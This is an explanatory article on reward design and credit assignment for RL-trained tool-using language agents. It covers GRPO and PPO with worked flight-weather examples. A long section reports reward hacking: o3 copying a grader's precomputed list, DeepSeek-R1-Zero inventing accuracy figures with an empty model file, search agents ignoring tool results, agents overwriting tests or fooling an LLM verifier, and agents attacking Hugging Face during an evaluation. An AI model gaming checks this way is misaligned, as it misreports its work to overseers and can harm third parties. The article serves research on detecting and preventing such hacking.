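# Reward design and credit assignment for multi-step tool-using language agents

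## How a tool-using language agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A tool-using language agent is a large language model that can write commands to tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. A surrounding program runs each command and appends the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command or its answer. Developers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt usually receives a single score at the end, after the agent may have made dozens of tool calls. That score may not measure what its designers wanted (the problem of reward design), and even if it does, it does not show which calls helped (the problem of credit assignment).

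### A task with two tool calls

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give a small example that already contains both problems: "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?" The agent needs two calls. With invented tool names and an invented traveller, they might be:

```
get_next_flight(passenger="user")
get_weather(city="Lisbon", date="12 December")
```

The first call might return a booking from London to Lisbon on 12 December. The agent can fill in the second call only after reading this result, because the question doesn't mention Lisbon. The weather tool then returns 17 degrees and light rain, and the agent reports this to the user.

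One model output, together with the tool result that follows it, is a *turn*. The attempt above has three: the flight lookup, the weather lookup, and the final answer, which no tool result follows. A *trajectory* is the complete attempt, with all the outputs and all the results in order. If $x$ is the user's question, $a_t$ the model's output at turn $t$ and $o_t$ the tool result, this trajectory is

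$$\tau = (x, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, a_2).$$

It ends when the agent gives its answer, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Some systems have the model write all its tool calls in one output. In the format that Kulkarni and colleagues use for training, the model writes both calls at once, with a placeholder for the first result, and a parser substitutes the real value when the calls run. The second call still depends on the first, but the model writes the weather query before seeing the flight record. An agent that works turn by turn can respond to an unexpected result, such as an error message or two bookings on the same day.

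The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to each possible output $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ of everything in the model's input so far. The symbol $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same question produces different trajectories on different attempts, and the training methods below depend on this variation.

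### What the agent cannot see

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the flight question, it includes the airline's entire booking database, but the agent has seen only one record. In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the database, and the agent reads or changes it only through tool calls. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which trains agents on a successor to that benchmark, also counts the customer's goal as part of the hidden state. File systems and websites are partly hidden too. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that an agent learns what a file system contains only by running commands that list or print files, and that a web page has session data and running scripts that never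 appear in the text the agent receives.

This arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and it is why the policy above depends on the history $h_t$ and not on the state. Often the model does not get the full history either. For example, *Back to the Definition* (2026) uses a prompt for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, that contains the most recent observations and actions, the number of steps taken and a list of permitted actions.

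Hidden state makes it harder to judge a step fairly. Suppose the airline had rebooked the traveller to Porto but the lookup tool returned the old record. Asking for the weather in Lisbon would then lead to a wrong answer, even though it was a sensible step given the record the agent had. Zhang distinguishes such gaps in information from bad decisions, and observes that most current credit assignment methods do not make this distinction.

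Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly avoided these complications. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes it as a single-step decision process in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and is given a score, and then the episode ends.

### Where the reward comes from

The *reward* is a number that scores the agent's behaviour, and the *verifier* is the program or model that computes it. A verifier for the flight question could compare the agent's answer with the forecast for Lisbon on 12 December and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the final result.

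Verifiers for larger tasks follow the same pattern. In software repair, the agent receives a bug description and a codebase, and has to change the code to fix the bug. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs two sets of tests on the changed code. The first set reproduces the bug and failed before the change, while the second covers other behaviour and passed before it. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In *τ-bench*, the reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first is whether the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is whether the agent told the customer everything the task required. An agent that processes a refund correctly but doesn't tell the customer a required amount gets a reward of 0.

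All of these verifiers check only the agent's final result, not the steps it took to get there. This makes reward hacking possible, where the agent earns the reward in an unintended way without doing the task.

The aim of training is to find parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible. In the general theory a trajectory's total is a sum of rewards from every step, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Work on tool use often simplifies this. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), for instance, drops the discounted sum and maximises only the final reward of each trajectory:

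$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

### The policy gradient

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, since the possible trajectories are far too many. Training estimates from samples how a small change in the parameters would alter it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the estimate, which for an agent that acts on its history is

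$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the output $a_t$ more probable in that situation. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the output did than a baseline. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the move. The formula averages over the $N$ sampled steps.

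A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In practice, every token therefore needs an advantage, except the tokens of tool results. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which keeps tool results in the model's input as context but leaves them out of the training objective. The model did not write the booking record, and if training rewarded it for producing such records, it might start to invent them.

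The formula does not settle where the advantage comes from. Two answers dominate.

### GRPO: comparison within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The current policy produces a group of $G$ trajectories, the verifier scores them, and trajectory $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives

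$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in trajectory $i$ gets this same number. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; Kulkarni and colleagues used groups of eight for tool calls.

A group of four is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Trajectory | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
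|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the flight, asked for Lisbon on 12 December, answered correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Looked up the flight, asked for the weather in London, the departure city | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Looked up the flight, asked for the weather in Lisbon today | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Skipped the lookup and guessed Paris | 0 | −0.58 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages add up to zero.

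With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on the fraction $p$ of the group that succeeded. It is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, but if four succeed, each gets exactly 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

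If all the trajectories in a group have the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This happens often. When Song and colleagues had two strong models attempt software issues from four public collections, three to twelve times each, the models either always solved or always failed most of the issues. Identical rewards may also help explain a result from Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a reward only for valid format and a correct answer. The trained model solved 94 per cent of the tasks that needed one call and about 1 per cent of those that needed two, as the flight question does. Before training, and without worked examples in its prompt, it had solved none of the two-call tasks. A model that starts at zero will produce many groups in which every answer is wrong. Once it has learned the format,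 all the trajectories in such a group get the same reward, so it learns nothing from them.

### PPO: comparison with a prediction

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, which Schulman and colleagues developed on simulated robots and video games, uses a learned baseline instead. Alongside the policy it trains a *value function* $V(h_t)$, often called a critic, which predicts from the history so far how much reward is still to come. The change in the prediction from one step to the next, plus any reward $r_t$ received on the way, is

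$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of these changes, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the sum looks. Take trajectory 2 from the table, and suppose the value function predicts 0.25 at the start, 0.50 once the flight record is in, and 0.05 after the query about London. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ the flight lookup gets +0.25, the London query −0.45 and the final answer −0.05. These are the verdicts one would want, but they are only as good as the predictions. They also depend on $\lambda$: at $\lambda = 1$ each advantage becomes the final reward minus the prediction, and the flight lookup drops to −0.25. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for doing without a value function in language models. It is usually another model about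 as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train predictions that are accurate at every earlier one.

GRPO kept PPO's other main device, a limit on how much one batch of trajectories can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Both methods maximise

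$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

so that with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the objective offers no further gain for making a good token more than 20 per cent likelier than it was. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any. One task on which training went badly wrong accounts for the negative sign. Kulkarni and colleagues update the policy only once per batch, in which case $\rho$ equals 1 and the objective has the same gradient as the plain formula.

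### Two design questions

The designer of such a system has to decide what to reward and how to divide the reward among the steps. Trajectory 2 raises both questions. The verifier could give it 0 because the answer is wrong, or give it some reward for the valid and successful flight lookup. Whatever the total, the training procedure must then divide it between the lookup and the query about London. Plain GRPO with an outcome reward gives −0.58 to both, although the same correct lookup received +1.73 in trajectory 1.

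A designer can change what the reward measures without changing how credit is divided among the steps, and vice versa. The reward that Kulkarni and colleagues propose checks the format of the tool calls, their arguments and whether they ran, as well as the final answer. It adds these checks into one number for the trajectory, and every token still receives the same advantage. In PPO with an outcome reward, the verifier checks only the final answer, but the value function gives different steps different advantages.

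How much the division matters depends on how many steps there are. Zhang gives typical ranges for several environments in common use:

| Environment | Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, WebShop | Simulated chores; a simulated online shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
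| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Measured lengths mostly fit the column of turns. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that successful runs by a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 8.7 steps in ALFWorld and 5.1 in WebShop. For software repair, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports averages between 66 and 77 steps, depending on the model and its training data. Song and colleagues found that most solved issues took 20 to 60 turns. Only about 5 per cent of their solved attempts ran past 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, so the token counts for software repair look high by comparison, though failed attempts tend to be longer. Sessions in which a user keeps adding requests can run much longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which simulates such users, one of the longest sessions took the agent more than 1,000 steps.

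In the flight task, a person can read four trajectories and see where each went wrong. A group of eight software-repair trajectories of 60 turns each contains 480 turns, but an outcome verifier returns only eight numbers, each 0 or 1. Zhang cautions against concluding from this that the noise grows by a fixed multiple with trajectory length, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in a trajectory vary together.

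## How agents earn an outcome reward without doing the task

An outcome verifier checks only the final result, so training reinforces every trajectory that passes, including those that skip the work. Suppose the traveller in the flight question goes to Lisbon most weeks. An agent that always asks for the weather in Lisbon, without looking up the booking, will often be right. When it is, GRPO gives its trajectory the same advantage as one that looked up the booking.

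An invented group of eight shows how a shortcut can displace honest work. Three trajectories take the shortcut and all of them pass. Five do the task properly and only one passes. Half the group has succeeded, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The shortcut averages +1, while honest work averages (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group passes, trajectories of a kind that passes a fraction $q$ of the time have an average advantage of

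$$\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Training reinforces a shortcut when trajectories that use it pass more often than the group as a whole. The shortcut therefore has the largest advantage on tasks the agent can't yet do honestly, and no advantage where honest attempts pass just as often. The agent also has to produce the shortcut by chance before training can reinforce it.

Tools give agents more ways to earn the reward without doing the task. A model without tools can only write text for the verifier to score, but an agent with access to a computer can also read files left alongside the task, change files that the verifier uses, and skip steps whose outputs nobody checks.

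The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "process-outcome decoupling", meaning that a check on final answers can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Sometimes the verifier passes a wrong result, such as a program with a bug that better tests would have caught. Sometimes the result is right but the agent didn't do what the task required, as with the lucky guess about Lisbon, which no check of the answer would catch.

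### Forms of outcome-reward hacking

Four forms cover most of what researchers have observed in agents with tools.

| Form | What the agent does | Can the result still be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping required work | Leaves out a required check, or invents an intermediate result that it should have computed | Sometimes |
| Inferring the answer from nearby data | Takes the answer from material that is not part of the problem | Usually |
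| Calling a tool without using its result | Makes the expected call, then answers from memory or by guessing | Often |
| Altering what the check reads | Changes a test, a setting or a measurement that the score depends on | Rarely |

Other exploits target weaknesses in the verifier. An agent may tailor its work to the tests it can see, or produce output that a poorly written checking program parses incorrectly. The verifier can also be a language model. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to write text that caused such a verifier to wrongly accept its output.

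### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often models use such exploits when an honest solution is available. The model has 15 minutes per task in a sandbox without a network connection, where it can run commands and Python code and read and write files. The tasks come from four families, each with six steps: processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Thaman built the environment to resemble common evaluation practice, with grading scripts and leftover data where the agent can read them, and the instructions don't mention monitoring.

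Thaman gives every run two separate scores. A program outside the sandbox checks whether the result is correct by recomputing the answer on hidden data. Fixed rules, applied to the log of commands and file accesses, determine whether the agent used an exploit. A run can produce a correct result and still use an exploit. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It found a precomputed list among the grader's files and copied it in two calls. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file, which passed the submission checker. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, the model explicitly justified 72 per cent of exploits, typically by saying that the shortcut would save time.

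In the independent regime, the benchmark scores each task on its own. In the chained regime, the agent must complete two to seven tasks in order, each of which needs files from the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman's explanation is that the agent can check its own work until the fifth step, which in every family is the first one graded on data the agent cannot see.

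The table gives the results for 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Correct (%) | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
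| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The hard tasks have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same exploits. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks. The rise from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but a rise across all 13 models is very unlikely to be. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which a shortcut becomes more attractive as honest work becomes less likely to succeed. The benchmark doesn't train the models, so it shows only how they behave after training.

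Thaman then hardened the environment by varying file names or intermediate data between tasks, verifying each step, putting the grader and its files out of reach, and removing the leftover data. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent. (The standard-task rates in the table average only 4.6 per cent, so the 6.5 presumably reflects a different mix of tasks.) Protecting the grader reduced the rate most on its own, to 3.8 per cent. Removing leftover data reduced it to 4.1, verifying steps to 4.4 and varying the names or data to 5.2.

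The share of correct results fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. This suggests that agents often took shortcuts on tasks they could have done honestly, as o3 did on the log task once the precomputed list was removed. But exploits fell partly because the shortcuts were no longer available, and agents may be just as inclined to look for them.

### What two sibling models can show about cause

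The benchmark's most direct evidence about training comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

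The rates for single families need some caution. V3's rate on data processing was 0.4 per cent, which is at least one exploit in about 250 scored attempts. But Thaman describes ten instances per family for each model, which makes at most 60 attempts if each instance includes all six steps.

The overall gap between R1-Zero and V3 is still large, and differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain it. The cause must come after pretraining, but the comparison doesn't identify it. R1-Zero didn't receive V3's fine-tuning, which may itself discourage exploits. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which could help it find shortcuts. Even if reinforcement learning is the cause, the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding only outcomes from the effect of checking them badly. Separating the two would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks and changing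 only the reward. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association.

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show the same pattern, with those trained mainly for reasoning by reinforcement learning using exploits more often than the others. But the models also differ in many other ways. The two Claude 4.5 models are a counterexample because they used no exploits on the standard tasks, although Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training.

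METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a July 2026 incident, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Here too, the finding does not establish that training caused the behaviour.

### Search agents that do not use what they find

A copied list leaves a trace in the log. An agent that searches and then ignores the results leaves a log that looks normal, and its answer may be correct. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They define it as earning a high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They trace it to the usual reward for search agents,

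$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of correct formatting against a correct answer. A model that already knows the answer from pretraining can earn both parts by running a search and ignoring it. The habit becomes harmful later, when the model meets a question whose answer has changed or that it never knew.

Ma and colleagues looked for the behaviour in a search agent called DeepResearcher, which they trained with this reward. They first tracked how evenly it spread its calls over the $K$ available tools, using

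$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. The value is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one, and it fell during training. With an enlarged set of tools, the trained agent sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the tool that opens and reads web pages. They also replaced the contents of tool responses with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on reasoning as if it had found the information.

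The replacement test comes closest to the definition because it changes the evidence and checks whether behaviour changes. Ma and colleagues say the pattern was consistent, but they show only one reasoning step from the test and give no rate. The tool shares are weaker evidence, since an agent that uses only web search may still depend entirely on its search results.

One proposed training method requires the agent to state, after each tool response, whether the response was helpful and to cite the passages it relies on. Each step receives a citation reward of +1 if this declaration is well formed and consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The rewards are then averaged over the steps.

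A second reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. If the agent called a response helpful, the training program swaps the cited passages for unrelated text and measures how the probability of the verdict "helpful" changes. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6. If the agent called the response unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful". The main experiments test only one step per trajectory to save computation.

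The third part scores the answer:

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}.$$

Here a language model judges how well the cited passages support the answer and whether the answer is correct. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks as the agent's answers improve, so the emphasis of training shifts from support to correctness. The reward for the whole trajectory is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the format is invalid.

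These rewards also have gaps. The citation reward checks whether a passage exists but not whether it is relevant. The sensitivity reward could teach a model to trust anything that looks relevant, because the inserted passage need not be true. It also tests only the model's verdict on the evidence, so the final answer could still come from memory.

The method did raise accuracy compared with DeepResearcher trained with the same tools, on all seven question-answering datasets that Ma and colleagues used. The share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 61.7 to 67.2 per cent on HotpotQA and from 67.4 to 78.0 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA, the two datasets used in training, and by 4.2 to 8.5 points on the other five. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, is a more independent test because the training reward already included a language model's judgement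 of correctness. F1 also rose on all seven datasets, but by less, between 0.6 and 7.6 points.

The new agent's score also fell less when a useless tool was added. On biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset, it dropped from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of the original two-tool DeepResearcher dropped from 38.9 to 31.8. The comparison is confounded because the new agent was first fine-tuned on worked examples by GPT-5, but that fine-tuning alone gave only 45.5 per cent on HotpotQA, so it can't explain all the gains. Ma and colleagues also report a more balanced use of tools. None of these figures directly measures how often the final answers depend on the evidence.

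### Do outcome rewards cause hacking?

Experiments that change only the verifier give better evidence about cause. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on logic puzzles without tools, changing only the verifier. Each puzzle describes some trains, and the model must give a rule that predicts which of them go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weaker verifier checks only whether the rule labels each train correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. The stricter verifier renames the trains before checking, so the list fails but a real rule still passes.

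When trained with the weaker verifier, the model increasingly wrote answers that passed the weak check but failed the strict one. This began midway through training and kept growing. When trained with the stricter verifier, the gap between the two checks stayed near zero. Both verifiers scored only the final answer, so in this experiment the weak check caused the hacking, and rewarding outcomes was not enough to cause it alone.

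Agents with tools also learn to exploit a weak check. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on coding tasks with known loopholes. Both reliably learned to hack and also hacked in new environments with a different structure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) produced the same behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model by letting it overwrite the tests. The paper's best countermeasures, which included penalties for detected hacks, kept performance comparable to that of models trained without the loophole.

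Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on the hackable coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov and added a comparison with ordinary coding tasks. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and from versions of it that they had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. On the hackable tasks, an agent could make up to 32 tool calls. They measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. The prompt tells the agent to stop if it finds such a contradiction.

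Training on hackable tasks raised gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate from 3 to 38 per cent on the version of ImpossibleBench with short programming problems. The two rule-trained models reached 52 and 13 per cent, a difference that Khursheed and colleagues consider within the variation between training runs. Mixing in conversations that rewarded the model for following its rules did not reduce hacking on these tasks.

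For comparison, they trained the two rule-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the original tests before grading so that an agent could not pass by editing them. Both models hacked less after this training on the version of ImpossibleBench that uses bugs in real codebases. On the short problems, however, one model's hacking rate stayed at 0.5 per cent and the other's rose to 6.4 per cent. On a separate set of mostly written tasks that invite gaming, the first model's rate rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

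This result contradicts the claim that outcome rewards always increase hacking. The two kinds of training used different tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the tests. The ordinary training also had only one run per model and left out the original gpt-oss-20b. The clear fall in hacking came on the benchmark most like the training tasks, so it may not carry over to other work.

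A weak check does not always increase hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 short Python tasks without tools, using as the reward either the original tests, about three per task, or a stronger set of about 105. After 400 training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed almost equally well on new tasks with either reward, differing by 0.20 percentage points.

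The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Chuyifei Zhang examined 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the stronger set, and found that 48 per cent contained real errors. But the share of such programs did not grow during training in any of the three model families studied, and untrained models made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded errors the models already made, without teaching the models to exploit the tests.

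The way advantages are calculated may explain why this differs from the train puzzles. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle and is easier than finding a rule, so training keeps reinforcing the same trick. A buggy program passes only the tests for its own task, and a correct program would pass them too, so training doesn't generally favor buggy programs over correct ones. The models were also small and the tasks short. An agent that can inspect its environment over dozens of turns has many more chances to find an exploit that works on every task.

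### How much depends on the check

When an agent is rewarded for a wrong final result, the check is mostly at fault. The clearest evidence comes from Helff and colleagues, whose stricter verifier kept hacking near zero while still rewarding only the final answer. The ordinary bug-fixing training provides weaker evidence for this. An exploit also has to be easy to find and useful across many tasks before it spreads. None of these experiments varied both the strength of the check and whether the reward covered the steps, so we can't use them to quantify each factor's contribution.

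When an agent gets the right result but skips the required work, the main problem is that only the outcome is rewarded. The list that o3 copied was correct, and a search agent can also answer correctly from memory while ignoring its search. Even a perfect check of the result would reward both. A designer can remove the shortcut from the environment, as Thaman did with the list, or require evidence of the work, as in the step-by-step verification that cut exploits from 6.5 to 4.4 per cent. The remaining option is to reward the steps themselves, although agents can hack those rewards too.

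## Rewards for intermediate steps

A step reward is a score for something the verifier can check before the trajectory ends, such as a well-formed or successful tool call. It can separate attempts that an outcome reward scores the same. Suppose all eight attempts at the flight question fail, but five look up the booking first. An outcome reward alone gives GRPO no training signal from this group. Adding a small reward for the lookup gives those five attempts a positive advantage and the other three a negative one. However, the agent may learn to collect step rewards instead of answering the question.

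Rewards for intermediate steps are commonly based on a tool call's format, how it compares with a worked solution, whether it ran, or how many calls the agent made. Trained models can also score steps, but fixed rules compute most of the rewards described here.

### Format checks and matching

A format check rewards the agent if its output has the required parts in the required order, for example reasoning followed by a tool call that the parser can read. An agent can earn this reward with a well-formed call to the wrong tool. GRPO limits this problem because, once every attempt in a group has the right format, the reward raises all their scores equally and cancels out of the advantages.

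A matching reward asks for more. It compares the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, which is a worked solution written in advance. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add a format reward of 0 or 1 to a correctness reward between −3 and 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}}+r_{\text{param}}+r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}}-3.$$

$r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of tool names that the agent and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. $r_{\text{param}}$ is the same ratio for argument names, computed for each reference call and then summed. $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of argument values that match exactly. The highest possible total, $S_{\max}$, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their arguments. If there are several calls, the program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives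 the highest score.

For the weather step of the flight question, the reference call has two arguments, so $S_{\max}$ is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

| Agent's call | Name | Argument names | Values | Correctness | With format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, Lisbon, "12 December" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weather, London, "12 December" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weather, Lisbon, "12/12" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
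| Weather, Lisbon, no date | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Flight lookup again | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The London call leads to a wrong answer, while the tool might well accept "12/12" and return the right forecast. Both calls get 2.5 because the reward measures how closely a call resembles the reference.

An agent could also exploit the formula, because the reward doesn't depend on how many calls it makes to the right tool. If it asked for the weather in London, Porto, Paris and Lisbon at once, it would still get 4, since the program would pair the Lisbon call with the reference and ignore the rest. An extra call would lower the reward only if it went to a different tool (by 0.75 points here, through the name ratio).

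Qian and colleagues trained four small models with this reward on 4,000 examples, cutting longer trajectories into single steps, each with the recorded history as its input. The table compares these models with the untrained models and with models trained to imitate the same 4,000 examples. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests many kinds of tool calls. Bamboogle asks questions that require combining several facts and scores only the final answer. The models answered the Bamboogle questions with a web search tool, a setting they had not trained on.

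| Model | BFCL, untrained (%) | BFCL, imitation (%) | BFCL, ToolRL (%) | Bamboogle, untrained (%) | Bamboogle, imitation (%) | Bamboogle, ToolRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 30.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 34.4 | 48.8 | 52.0 |

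The models clearly learned to write better calls from the reward, but they improved much less on long tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 7B model's score rose from 4.3 to 18.1 per cent, while the other three models stayed below 4 per cent. Training on isolated steps may partly explain this.

When Qian and colleagues removed partial credit and rewarded correctness only if the calls matched the reference completely, the BFCL score of the 1.5B model fell from 46.2 to 36.7 per cent and that of the Llama model from 44.1 to 36.0, but the 3B Qwen model lost only 1.6 points.

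The weights mattered too. When format and correctness had equal maximum weight, the 1.5B model's overall score fell to 39.5 per cent. Its accuracy on one large category of ordinary calls hardly changed (78.0 per cent before, 78.6 after). But on BFCL questions that offer only irrelevant tools, the share in which the model correctly made no call dropped from 56.4 to 16.4 per cent. A bonus for longer reasoning reduced that share to 4.5 per cent and the overall score to 33.2. The bonus made the models write more, but it improved the overall score of only one of the three models tested, by less than a point.

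### Paying for successful calls

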